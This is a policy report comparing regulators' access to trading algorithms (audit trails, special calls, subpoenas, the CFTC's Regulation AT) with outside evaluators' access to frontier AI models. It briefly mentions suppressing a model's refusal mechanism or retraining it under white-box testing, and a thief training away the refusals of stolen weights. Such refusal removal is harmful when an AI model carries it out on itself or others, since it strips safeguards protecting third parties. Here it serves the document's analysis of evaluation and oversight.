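# Regulator access to proprietary trading algorithms and its lessons for oversight of frontier AI models

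## What regulators ask to see and the legal routes they use

Financial regulators collect large amounts of confidential data from trading firms. In 2015 and 2016, one American agency also tried, unsuccessfully, to gain access to the firms' source code without a subpoena. Governments now face a similar choice about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers keep these models' inner workings secret, partly to protect their business and partly because a leak could be dangerous.

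A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides when and how to trade. It applies its rules to prices and other market data, then sends, changes or cancels orders without a person approving each one. Some algorithms trade for profit on the firm's own account, while others only split a customer's large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, oil or a share index. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the markets for stocks and the options listed on them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

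By 2014 more than 95% of trading on US futures exchanges was electronic, and automated systems were on at least one side of almost 80% of the volume in some asset classes, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). By then two accidents had made regulators want to see more of these systems. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost and regained about 1,000 points within 20 minutes, according to the law-firm blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, which traces the CFTC's interest in trading code to that day. In August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, switched on a faulty algorithm that placed about $7 billion of mistaken orders in less than an hour and cost the firm $460 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025). It was the CFTC that went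 on to ask for source code, although Knight's failure was in stocks, which the SEC regulates.

### What there is to ask for

A regulator examining a trading algorithm can ask for records of what it did, a description of how it works, its source code, or evidence about the controls around it. These differ considerably in what they reveal and in how much a leak would hurt the firm, so people often cause confusion by calling them all "the algorithm".

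The basic record is the audit trail, a time-stamped list of orders, changes, cancellations and trades. Big futures exchanges require firms with direct connections to keep one for five years. Many trading systems also write log files of their own actions, which can show why an order went out. At a public roundtable in June 2016, a participant from the trading firm Optiver told the CFTC how staff search the log to find out whether a human action, a piece of market data, a changed setting or the code triggered an order.

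A description explains an algorithm's strategy and design in ordinary language. The first draft of the CFTC's rule, from December 2015, would have required firms to document both for their proprietary trading software, along with any changes they put into live use. A description takes the least expertise to read, but the regulator has to rely on whoever wrote it.

Source code is the human-readable instructions of a program. The CFTC defined it broadly to include scripts, formulas and logic built into chips, as well as configuration files and parameters, such as the settings for order size, price and number of orders. These settings matter because the same program can trade differently with a different cap on order size. The definition excluded the code of general-purpose tools. One commenter had worried that if a trader built an algorithm in a spreadsheet, Microsoft would have to disclose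 Excel's source code. For an automated trading firm, the code is usually its most valuable trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Controls are the limits and procedures around the program, such as caps that stop an outsized order before it reaches the exchange, tests before a new version goes live, and monitoring by staff who can shut the system off. A regulator can examine most of this without learning the trading strategy.

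An AI developer holds a rough counterpart to each.

| At a trading firm | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Audit trails and log files | The model's outputs, and logs of how people and other programs have used it |
| Description of strategy and design | Documentation: intended behaviour, known hazards, methods and results of the developer's own tests |
| Source code and settings | Model weights and training details |
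| Risk controls, testing and supervision | Safety procedures: filters on requests and answers, monitoring, incident tracking, limits on staff access |

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. Training details are the data, methods, code, compute and intermediate versions used to make it. A developer can disclose all or part of this information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades how much an outside examiner might learn about training data. A cautious developer names the topics and websites it excluded. A more forthcoming one also gives the share of the data that has both harmless and harmful uses. At the top of the scale, the examiner gets a full breakdown of the data and an explanation of how the developer selected and filtered it, and can run controlled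 searches of it.

### Degrees of access to a model

An examiner can't learn everything from documents and will usually want to test the model as well. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, the examiner sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, and white-box access gives full access to the weights and internals.

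Suppose an examiner asks a model for help breaking into a company's network, and the model refuses. With black-box access, she can see the refusal but not how the model produced it. She can rephrase the question, perhaps hundreds of times, and count how often the model complies. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that ordinary ChatGPT users have this same kind of access.

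With grey-box access, she asks the same question and also sees the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. She might find that it gave a 60% chance to a word that opens a refusal and 30% to one that opens an answer (invented figures). One query gives her these probabilities, which she would otherwise need a great many queries to estimate.

With white-box access, an evaluator can watch the model's internal activity as it processes a question, suppress the part of the computation that leads it to refuse, or retrain it on her own examples. This gives her a much better chance of finding out whether the model is unable to help or was only trained not to.

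Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, at the white-box end of the scale, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also accept that black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets, since the developer may let the examiner question a version of the model without its safety training. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) extends "white-box" to cover training data and internal documents. Casper and colleagues put access to that material in a separate category, "outside-the-box", which seems the better usage because a developer can hand over either the documents or the weights without the other.

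Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner can run any process she likes on the model but cannot copy the weights. She lacks custody, which means holding one's own copy of code, data or weights rather than examining them where the owner keeps them. The distinction between access and custody also applies to trading code. A regulator can have very deep access and no custody, or custody of something quite shallow, such as a database of trades.

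### Where code and weights part company

Source code and weights share a row in the table because each is the working system itself rather than a report about it. The comparison is otherwise weaker than it looks.

A competent programmer with only a screen can read source code and work out what the program will do if prices suddenly fall, though this is not easy. Several commenters told the CFTC that its staff would find trading code unintelligible, and some said that the cause of a trading problem could not be identified from code without other context. An AI model's weights are billions of numbers with no comments or variable names, and an examiner would learn next to nothing by reading them. She has to run the model, probe its internals or modify it, which requires computing power, specialist tools and permission to experiment.

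Training details are more like source code than the weights are, in that people can read them and a rival who did so could copy the methods.

Theft also works differently for trading programs. To make money, a trading program needs its firm's capital, data feeds, fast connections and often machines in the same building as the exchange's. A thief who has only the code does not have a working business, and any edge the code had will shrink as markets change. The theft can still do damage, because a competitor who understands the code may be able to anticipate the firm's orders.

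Model weights remain much more useful than trading algorithms when taken outside the company that developed them. Anyone with the file and the matching software and hardware can run the model and modify it. Hurel and colleagues note, for example, that anyone can run, fine-tune or inspect open-weight models, which their developers publish for download. A stolen model loses its commercial lead as newer ones overtake it, but it keeps its abilities, and the thief can try to train away its refusals. So the loss from a leaked trading algorithm falls mainly on the firm that wrote it, while a leaked frontier model could harm people who have never dealt with its developer.

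### Who has to agree

The CFTC can obtain a firm's information through four routes: voluntary submissions, subpoenas, inspections and special calls. The information's owner has less say in each than in the one before. The first three appear in the agency's *Rules Relating to Investigations*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations. Special calls come from the agency's separate rules on market oversight.

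Under a voluntary agreement, the owner decides whether to share anything and, if so, what, for how long and on what terms. The regulator needs no legal authorisation, and the owner can decline without having to contest an order. Much of the outside testing of frontier models has relied on such agreements. Hurel and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Testing time can be short. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

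A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence, enforced through a court, where the recipient can contest it. At the CFTC, the commissioners must authorise subpoenas for each investigation in an order that describes the investigation's scope, gives its legal authority and designates who may issue the subpoenas. The recipient can ask to see that order. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the eCFR text lets the head of enforcement, with the general counsel's agreement, ask a federal court to compel compliance. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, wrote that an owner can dispute the scope, timing and manner of the demand, and whether a legal privilege protects the material. The agency can still obtain a subpoena easily, as Giancarlo stressed even though he wanted to keep the subpoena requirement for source code.

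Subpoenas typically belong to enforcement investigations, where staff suspect a violation. For market oversight, the CFTC can demand information without a subpoena by issuing a special call. The CFTC's *Special Calls* (2007) explains that these calls obtain information firms do not routinely report, such as details of positions too small to trigger a report, when a market needs unusually close watching or when staff are auditing firms' reporting. The same 2007 rule let the Director of the Division of Market Oversight issue special calls without going to the commissioners. The power was still in force in July 2026, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Special calls for information on open contracts*, and it covered data on futures and option positions, not software.

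In 2016 the CFTC proposed a stricter version of the special call for source code, which the commissioners would have to approve each time. The owner would have no part in that internal check. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends observed that no rules existed for disputing such a call. A firm that refused could presumably have made its case in a later enforcement action, but it would then have been defending itself against an alleged violation, which is a worse position than questioning a request. The owner loses more at this step than at any other, because a judge is no longer involved.

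Inspection power goes further still, giving a regulator a standing right to examine a regulated firm's records without a subpoena. The eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production* requires firms to open their records to "any representative" of the CFTC or the Justice Department. Staff need no vote or order, and the rule includes no step for the firm to object first. The firm must keep most records for at least five years and produce electronic records promptly, at its own expense, in the form staff reasonably specify.

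The CFTC's inspection power covers only the books and records that the law requires a firm to keep. Any CFTC examiner may ask for these, but the agency needs one of the other legal routes to get anything else. Transaction records have long been among the required records, and in December 2015 the CFTC proposed adding source code.

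## What financial regulators already collect from trading firms

In 2024 brokers and exchanges sent 154 trillion confidential records to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the central database of orders and trades in US stocks and listed options. Regulators also collect large traders' positions, written descriptions of trading strategies and evidence about firms' controls. They get almost all of this information without holding any source code.

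### One order through the Consolidated Audit Trail

For decades the SEC obtained trading data by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. An electronic version, still called "blue sheets", replaced the paper in the late 1980s and remains in use. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), blue sheets cover only completed trades and omit orders that were changed or cancelled.

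Cancelled orders are the main evidence of spoofing, in which a trader tries to move a price by placing orders he means to cancel. In August 2011 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-financed body that polices US brokers, announced a $175,000 fine for spoofing. Institutional Investor's *SEC and Finra Zero In on High Frequency Trading* describes the method. The trader placed small orders that improved the best quoted price for a stock, made larger trades through another firm that guaranteed to match that price, then cancelled the small orders. He tried to hide this by using an undisclosed outside brokerage account. A record of completed trades would show only the larger trades, which look ordinary, so an investigator also needs the cancelled orders and a way to link both to the same person.

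The CAT can supply both. Suppose an investor asks her broker on a Monday to buy 500 shares at no more than $20 each. The broker sends the order to an exchange, which fills 300 shares immediately, and she cancels the rest.

| What happens | Who reports it | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| The investor gives her broker the order | The broker | Time, stock, price limit, size, whether to buy or sell, and a code for the account |
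| The broker sends the order to the exchange | The broker and the exchange, separately | Where the order went, when it left and when it arrived |
| The exchange fills 300 shares | The exchange | Time, price and size of the trade |
| The investor cancels the other 200 | The broker and the exchange | Time of the cancellation, who asked for it and how many shares remained |

If the broker had passed the order to a second broker first, that firm would have added its own records.

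Each firm that handles an order gives it its own identifier. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, matches the identifier the broker sent with the one the exchange received. It does the same each time the order passes between firms, then gives the whole chain a single number. Before the CAT, regulators had to merge records from different systems themselves. The formats differed and some records had no field in common, so the work was slow and produced errors.

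A second link connects the orders of one customer. The broker converts the investor's tax number into a scrambled value, and an isolated part of the system scrambles it again to produce a customer code. The same tax number gives the same code at every broker, so an analyst can follow one person's trading across firms without knowing who they are. Staff must ask the broker for the person's name because the CAT no longer collects personal data. The method works less well for foreign customers, who may give different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several codes.

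The broker and the exchange must report Monday's events by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and FINRA CAT tells them about errors by noon that day. Regulators can see the raw data from 8 a.m. on Wednesday, and firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on Thursday. The corrected and linked version is ready on the sixth day after the trade. This timetable suits an investigation, but it would not have helped anyone stop Knight Capital's faulty algorithm, which did its damage in less than an hour.

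Only authorised regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may query the CAT, and only to carry out their duties under the securities laws. The exchanges have regulatory staff because US law requires them to police their own members. In a March 2026 order on the CAT's costs, the SEC listed its uses as reconstructing market events, monitoring trading, analysing markets before making rules, and investigating and punishing violations.

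The database records what an algorithm did but not the rules it followed. If an analyst saw that a program had cancelled thousands of orders just before they would have traded, she would have to infer the rule from the pattern or ask the firm.

### Who runs the CAT, and why it came late and cost so much

Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces the consolidated audit trail to the flash crash of 2010. The SEC ordered the system in July 2012 under Rule 613, but left the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and own it together. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA told the agency that the system was fully in place in July 2024.

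Some of the delay was technical. The SEC's 2019 *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* still described the exchanges' trading data as inconsistent. The exchanges also missed their first reporting deadline, in November 2017, and in early 2019 they replaced Thesys, the contractor building the database, with the FINRA subsidiary. That September, the SEC proposed requiring the exchanges to publish a complete implementation plan and quarterly progress reports, with financial consequences for delay, according to Markets Media's *SEC Proposes Transparency, Accountability to CAT* (2019). Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020.

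The form of ownership probably did not help. The owners compete with one another, and their committee decides almost everything by vote. FINRA and each exchange have one vote apiece, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. In October 2025 FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

Brokers have seats on the advisory committee of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) but no vote, and a federal appeals court has held that the law does not allow outsiders to have one. Brokers still pay two-thirds of the fee on each trade under the funding model that the SEC approved in March 2026, split equally between the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The exchanges and FINRA pay the other third. Another appeals court threw out the previous model in July 2025, after which the CAT ran on its reserves. The power to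 bill brokers under the new model ends in March 2028.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The SEC attributes the increase mainly to data volume. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of what arrived in 2024. Options were a large part of the growth, because market makers' computers revise their quotes whenever the underlying share moves. Price quotes for options rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to about 244 billion on a typical day in March 2025.

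On these figures, the cost of each record fell by more than half. The planners misjudged how much data automated trading would produce more than they misjudged the cost of storing and processing it. Because the rule required them to record everything, they could not collect less when the volume rose.

Costs fell when the SEC relaxed the rule to allow simpler processing of options quotes, cheaper storage for older files and more time for linking orders. The exchanges cut the 2025 budget to about $188 million by that November and set the 2026 budget at about $156 million. Under changes the SEC approved in 2026, they may also delete most data after three years and market makers' options quotes after six months, so investigators who start late will have less data than they would have had before.

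### The SEC's review and its proposal to take over

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public which regulatory tasks depend on the CAT, a database the agency had ordered. It also asked whether older data sources would be enough, and whether to scrap the CAT and build something else. On governance, it asked whether to change the voting, whether the SEC should own and operate the system itself, and whether for-profit exchanges should have free access if it did.

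The SEC's design questions were mostly about how much detail to give up to lower costs. It asked whether brokers and exchanges both need to report the same order, whether firms could report less often than daily, and whether everyone should use a common data format. FINRA CAT accepts several formats and uses computing power to convert them.

The SEC also asked about the customer codes, which the exchanges had earlier suggested abolishing to save money. Brokers whose customers the codes track were among those who resisted. They feared that regulators would send them many more individual requests without the codes. A smaller database would therefore not necessarily mean less work for the firms that supply it. The New York Stock Exchange said that its exchanges needed the codes to do their own policing.

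The SEC received hundreds of comments, according to *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026). SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, argued in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the agency should end the exchanges' plan and pay for the system from its own budget. Better Markets urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT any further.

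On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same information directly to the agency or a body it designates. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's annual appropriation. This would change who controls the budget more than who ultimately pays, since the SEC already recovers its appropriation through fees on exchanges, which pass them on to brokers and so to investors. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel among those who had supported such funding. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

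The proposal would also transfer ownership of the database from the exchanges and FINRA to the SEC. SEC staff already query the database, and what they could learn about any given order would hardly change.

The same proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, but the fastest trading programs react in far less than a millisecond. When two brokers' records are only a few milliseconds apart, an analyst can't be sure from the timestamps which firm acted first, so even a complete record of orders leaves open some questions about cause and effect.

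### Positions and special calls

Futures regulators rely heavily on data about who holds large positions. Under the CFTC's large-trader rules, brokers and clearing firms report daily on any customer whose positions exceed a threshold the agency sets for each commodity. They also identify who owns and controls the account. The CFTC says the reported positions usually make up 70 to 90 per cent of open contracts in a market. Exchanges also send the agency daily records of each transaction, with information about the orders behind it.

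CFTC staff can get information missing from the daily reports through special calls, which need no subpoena. When a trader crosses the threshold, staff can call for a form stating its ownership, line of business and reasons for using the market. They can also call for records of related holdings outside the exchange.

Suppose a company has sold a very large number of wheat futures. The daily report shows a position that would profit if the price fell. Through a special call, the CFTC might learn that the company owns a similar quantity of wheat in storage, and so is protecting itself against a fall rather than betting on one. The CFTC can determine this without knowing anything about the software that placed the orders.

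The SEC has a narrower large-trader rule for stocks and options. It covers anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. These traders must register with the agency and give the ID number it assigns them to every broker they use. SEC staff can then ask the brokers for records of all of a large trader's transactions.

### What SEC and FINRA examiners asked for

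In September 2011, Reuters reported that securities regulators had begun asking high-frequency traders for details of their strategies and, in some cases, their code (Lynch and Spicer, *Regulators seek trading secrets*, 2011). High-frequency firms use very fast algorithms to make a tiny profit on each of many trades. The report called the requests unprecedented. Its evidence for code requests is good but comes mainly from FINRA, while the SEC was mostly asking for other information.

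Tom Gira, who ran FINRA's market regulation unit, said his staff had requested code and settings while investigating suspicious trading. An unusually large wave of orders for a lightly traded stock might lead to such a request. FINRA usually focused on flawed code, to find out how it was built, how it worked and how the firm supervised it.

At the SEC, the requests came from examiners, who check firms' compliance and don't need to suspect wrongdoing. Some lawyers told Reuters that the SEC had also asked for code. Carlo di Florio, its head of examinations, called such requests "very rare" and said that examiners mostly wanted research papers on the reasoning and formulas behind a strategy. He said much the same in two other interviews from the period, in Institutional Investor and in Financial Planning's *SEC, FINRA Investigating Firms Engaged in High-Frequency Trading*. Both accounts may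 be right, since "very rare" allows for a few requests, but neither agency published a count.

Di Florio explained that code was often not the information his examiners most needed. One of their aims was to check whether hedge funds used the strategies they advertised to investors, and a paper setting out a trading model's purpose and logic is a sensible place to start. Such a paper is less useful for finding a programming mistake, because it describes what the program was meant to do. That may explain why FINRA, which was looking at programs that seemed to have gone wrong, asked for code more readily than the SEC did. Expertise may also have played a part, since the SEC then had only about half a dozen specialists in trading algorithms.

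These requests were less voluntary than they sounded. Financial Planning points out that examiners could subpoena the material if a firm refused.

By 2013 FINRA was also asking about algorithms more systematically. In July of that year, eleven months after Knight Capital's failure, it wrote to ten high-speed trading firms, according to the news report *FINRA Scrutinizes High-Speed Trading Firms*. FINRA's *Targeted Examination Letter on High Frequency Trading* (2013) contains nine sets of requests, none for source code.

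FINRA asked trading firms for the name and role of everyone who wrote, tested, installed or modified algorithms. It also asked whether the people who tested a program were independent of those who wrote it, whether traders could change a program's code or settings while it was running, and who had to approve such changes. Firms had to supply evidence of their reviews since January 2013 as well as their written procedures, which made it harder for them to rely on a good policy that nobody followed.

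Other requests concerned what happens when an algorithm malfunctions. FINRA asked how firms tested algorithms in extreme markets, when they would use a "kill switch" to shut one off, and whether the switch stopped a single algorithm, a trading desk or the whole firm. It also asked about safeguards against duplicate orders, excessive messages and unauthorised access to the code. Firms had to describe any malfunction that had cost them a material sum or disrupted the market.

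### Rules in the European Union and India

In the United States, examiners must use their general powers to request a description of a trading strategy, while European law expressly authorizes such requests. Article 17 of the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), adopted in 2014, requires firms to tell their national supervisor that they trade by algorithm. The supervisor may then demand, regularly or as a one-off, a description of the firm's strategies, the parameters and limits on its systems, its main compliance and risk controls, and details of its testing.

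Article 17 also allows the supervisor to request further information at any time about a firm's algorithmic trading and the systems it uses. The article does not mention source code. A supervisor could try to use this power to get it, but a firm could argue that the legislature would have listed source code if it had wanted supervisors to have it.

The technical standard that accompanies the article, a 2016 European Commission regulation, largely determines what a supervisor will find when it asks. Firms must test algorithms separately from their live systems and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once in an emergency. Each year they must assess their own systems and controls and write a validation report. For every material change to the trading software, they must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A supervisor investigating a malfunction can therefore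 find out which change came just before it, and whom to question, without reading the code. High-frequency firms must also keep detailed records of all their orders for five years.

European rules also require a firm's transaction report to identify any algorithm that made the investment decision or chose how to carry it out. A supervisor can then pick out one program's trades and compare them with the firm's description of it.

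India has gone further for small investors. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, issued a circular on algorithms that retail customers run through their brokers' systems. Brokers must register each algorithm with the exchange, and every order it sends must carry an identifier from the exchange, which the exchange can use to shut off a malfunctioning program. People who write their own programs need to register them only above a set rate of orders per second. SEBI first planned to apply the rules from August 2025 and then phased them in until April 2026.

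The SEBI circular divides algorithms by whether users can see their logic. A "white box" algorithm's logic is disclosed, so a user could reproduce it, while a "black box" algorithm's logic is hidden. (In AI testing, the same terms describe an examiner's access, not a customer's.) The provider of a black-box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must write a new report and register the algorithm again. SEBI therefore requires more documentation when the logic is hidden from customers, but that documentation is a report on the strategy rather than the program itself.

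The Indian and European rules differ mainly in timing. A European firm must be able to explain its algorithm when the supervisor asks, whereas an Indian provider must register one before customers can use it. Neither set of rules routinely requires firms to hand over code. In the American examinations, the clearest requests for code came from FINRA investigators who had already seen suspicious trading. Regulators otherwise worked from orders, positions, descriptions and evidence of controls, which they can check against one another. For example, if a firm says its algorithm buys gradually but its order records show thousands of sell orders cancelled within a second, an examiner can tell that something is wrong without reading the code.

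## The industry's case for requiring a subpoena, and how the proposal ended

The CFTC twice proposed a rule on trading code, called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The December 2015 draft would have made source code subject to the agency's inspection power, while the November 2016 draft would have required a special call approved by the commissioners. Trading firms and technology companies opposed both versions. J. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the three commissioners then in office, voted against the second.

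These critics wanted the CFTC to use a subpoena to get code, but few thought it should never see any. The Managed Funds Association and AIMA (2017), which represent hedge funds, accepted that the agency might need to examine code when investigating suspicious trading. Richard Gorelick, who ran the trading firm RGM Advisors, told Congress in July 2016 that parts of a program might show what a trader meant by placing certain orders (House Committee on Agriculture, *Examining the CFTC's Proposed Rule*, 2016).

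### What a subpoena could already do

Giancarlo wrote in his dissent that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, so the rule would change only whether owners had any say. Modern Markets Initiative (2017), which represents high-frequency trading firms, knew of no case in which the CFTC had been denied a subpoena it needed or had issued one and failed to get the information.

However, regulators typically issue subpoenas as part of investigations, and a market can malfunction even when no one is under suspicion. At the hearing, Collin Peterson, the committee's senior Democrat, said that markets from Treasury bonds to crude oil had seen 15 to 30 disruptions like the flash crash every year since 2010. To explain one of these, the CFTC might want to compare the programs of several firms that had done nothing wrong. It preferred to keep such work separate from its investigations.

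The futures industry's main trade association, FIA (2017), replied that the CFTC could write a subpoena procedure for market oversight and make its purpose clear in other ways. FIA knew of nothing in the agency's governing statute that would prevent this. The hedge fund groups attributed the CFTC's preference to staff convenience. The CFTC never gave an example of a disruption that it had been unable to explain using subpoenas.

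The agency's argument was stronger on preservation, since a subpoena cannot recover code that a firm has deleted. In February 2016 Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, told the same House committee that he was only asking firms to keep their code, so that the agency could get it through "the proper procedures" if a problem arose. Modern Markets Initiative (2016) pointed out that the draft went much further by letting anyone at the agency inspect the code.

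Gorelick and the hedge fund groups both suggested a compromise that would require firms to keep old versions of their code but make the CFTC use a subpoena to get them. This would have given Massad what he told Congress he wanted. The CFTC left the compromise out of its second draft, which suggests that it expected to want code outside its investigations too. The hedge fund groups predicted this, noting how regular special calls had become.

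### What a court adds

Giancarlo also observed that a subpoena and the new special call would both need a vote of the commissioners, so neither would be faster. If anything, the special call would have been slower to issue, because the commissioners would have had to approve every special call for code, whereas one vote can authorise subpoenas for a whole investigation. The special call would have saved time only later, if the owner objected.

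An owner who objects to a subpoena can make the agency go to court, but will probably lose. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and limited to relevant material. Giancarlo cited this case to show how easily the CFTC could get a subpoena.

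In practice, then, the right to go to court gives an owner more influence over the terms of disclosure than over whether it happens. In a March 2016 letter, FIA said that when the SEC subpoenas source code, it normally sees only the portions relevant to its investigation, under a protective order limiting their use. That could make a large difference to a firm like RGM, which had more than a million lines of code, because handing over the part that sent some suspicious orders is much less dangerous than handing over everything. A judge can also decide whether a file contains privileged legal advice before anyone at the agency reads it. FIA also argued, in Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*, that courts can weigh legal concerns outside the CFTC's remit.

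Requiring a subpoena delays access to the code. The delay does little harm when the code is evidence about a crash that has already happened, provided the firm has kept it. In an emergency, a demand for code would be too slow with or without a subpoena, and an exchange can cut off a malfunctioning program long before anyone could read its code.

The Constitution may require that businesses have some opportunity to object before handing over records. Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep a guest register, and made it a crime to refuse to show it to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The Court did not insist on a warrant or evidence of wrongdoing. Police could use an administrative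 subpoena, which an officer could issue on the spot, as long as the hotelier could ask for a review first.

The CFTC's first draft closely resembled the hotel rule. The second draft was better because staff needed the commissioners' approval to act, but the commissioners run the agency that wants the code, so they are hardly neutral.

*Patel* left an exception for closely regulated businesses, where inspectors may need no warrant. The Court had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. The CFTC could have argued that futures trading belonged on the list, because it is more heavily regulated than hotel-keeping.

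FIA argued that the 2015 draft would fail even then, under the test from the junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987). That test requires that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the business, that the inspections be necessary to serve that interest, and that the rules limit inspectors tightly enough to substitute for a warrant. FIA accepted that the CFTC had an interest in preventing market disruptions. But it argued that reading code was unnecessary because the agency lacked the staff to understand it, and it complained that the draft did not say which code inspectors could demand. The second draft partly answered that complaint by defining source code. FIA still thought the definition could cover programs that had no part in trading decisions, such as those that display information on a screen.

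### Trade secrets in the agency's hands

Gorelick told the committee that source code differs from ordinary business records, which describe completed transactions, because it contains information about a firm's "future business plans".

This is true, but the contrast is less sharp than he suggested. A large position or a written description of a strategy also gives clues to what a firm will do next, and regulators already collect both. Code is more precise than either. A rival might learn from a description that a firm buys one contract when its price falls too far below another's. He could also learn from the code how large the gap must be, how quickly the firm reacts and how much it buys, which is enough to start trading ahead of it.

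In a joint letter, eight trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, made the familiar objection that the CFTC would struggle to understand the code. Code that regulators struggle to understand could still be ruinous in a competitor's hands, because a competitor employs people who write similar programs and can profit from a single good idea. The CFTC would have far fewer specialists and would have to work out how a whole system behaved in a particular market.

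American law treats trade secrets as property, but the government can still demand them. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before they could sell a product, and the law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use it to evaluate competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that such data could be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property. It found a possible taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. Later data did not qualify because Monsanto had submitted it knowing the new terms, in exchange for permission to sell.

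Trading Technologies, a supplier of trading software, told the CFTC that its plan for source code would probably amount to an unconstitutional taking, according to JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2016). *Monsanto* only partially supports that claim. The harm in that case came from publishing the secrets or using them to help rivals, not from the agency having them. The CFTC proposed neither, and its statute forbids it to release trade secrets. A firm might have a claim to compensation if the agency deliberately disclosed its code, but it would have a much harder case if hackers stole the code. Property law therefore offered little protection against the theft that Giancarlo feared after recent breaches at other agencies.

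Giancarlo also objected that market oversight staff could pass code to the Division of Enforcement, which would then see it without a subpoena. He expected this to become routine. Yet it would be strange to forbid staff to report evidence of manipulation they came across in their work, and the CFTC's inspection power over ordinary records already extends to the Justice Department. The second draft did not require enforcement staff to get a subpoena before they could have the code itself. A narrower rule might have done so while still letting oversight staff report what they found.

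FIA pointed out that the CFTC could show the code to outside consultants and, subject to conditions, to Congress, other federal and state agencies, and foreign governments. Once staff had a copy, the Federal Records Act would probably prevent them from destroying it, except under the National Archives' rules or a court order. Giancarlo wanted the agency to promise to return code after each review, but that law could make this difficult. He also suggested that staff read the code on the owner's premises, which would largely avoid the problem.

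FIA also noticed a loophole. The CFTC said that special calls would replace ordinary inspection for source code, but the rule's text did not make them the only route, so staff could have kept using the old power. The agency could have closed this gap in a third draft with a sentence or two. It could also have written into the rule the possible safeguards that the second draft left to the staff's discretion, such as keeping code on computers with no network connection.

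### Whether other governments would copy the rule

Giancarlo predicted that the SEC would follow the CFTC's example, and that other agencies might then ask for the code of Apple's iPhone or Tesla's self-driving software. This was the weakest part of his dissent, because an agency can demand only what its own statute allows. A rule about futures traders would not have given any agency power over Apple.

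He had more reason to worry about foreign governments. In 2015 American officials opposed a Chinese plan to make companies that sold computer equipment to banks submit their source code. The eight trade groups recalled similar American objections to rules in India and South Korea. On 8 November 2015 the two hedge fund groups wrote to China's securities regulator to protest against a plan to inspect trading programs, which had deterred many of their members from trading there. Within weeks their own regulator proposed much the same thing. An American rule would have made such protests harder to sustain, although China had drawn up its plans without an American example.

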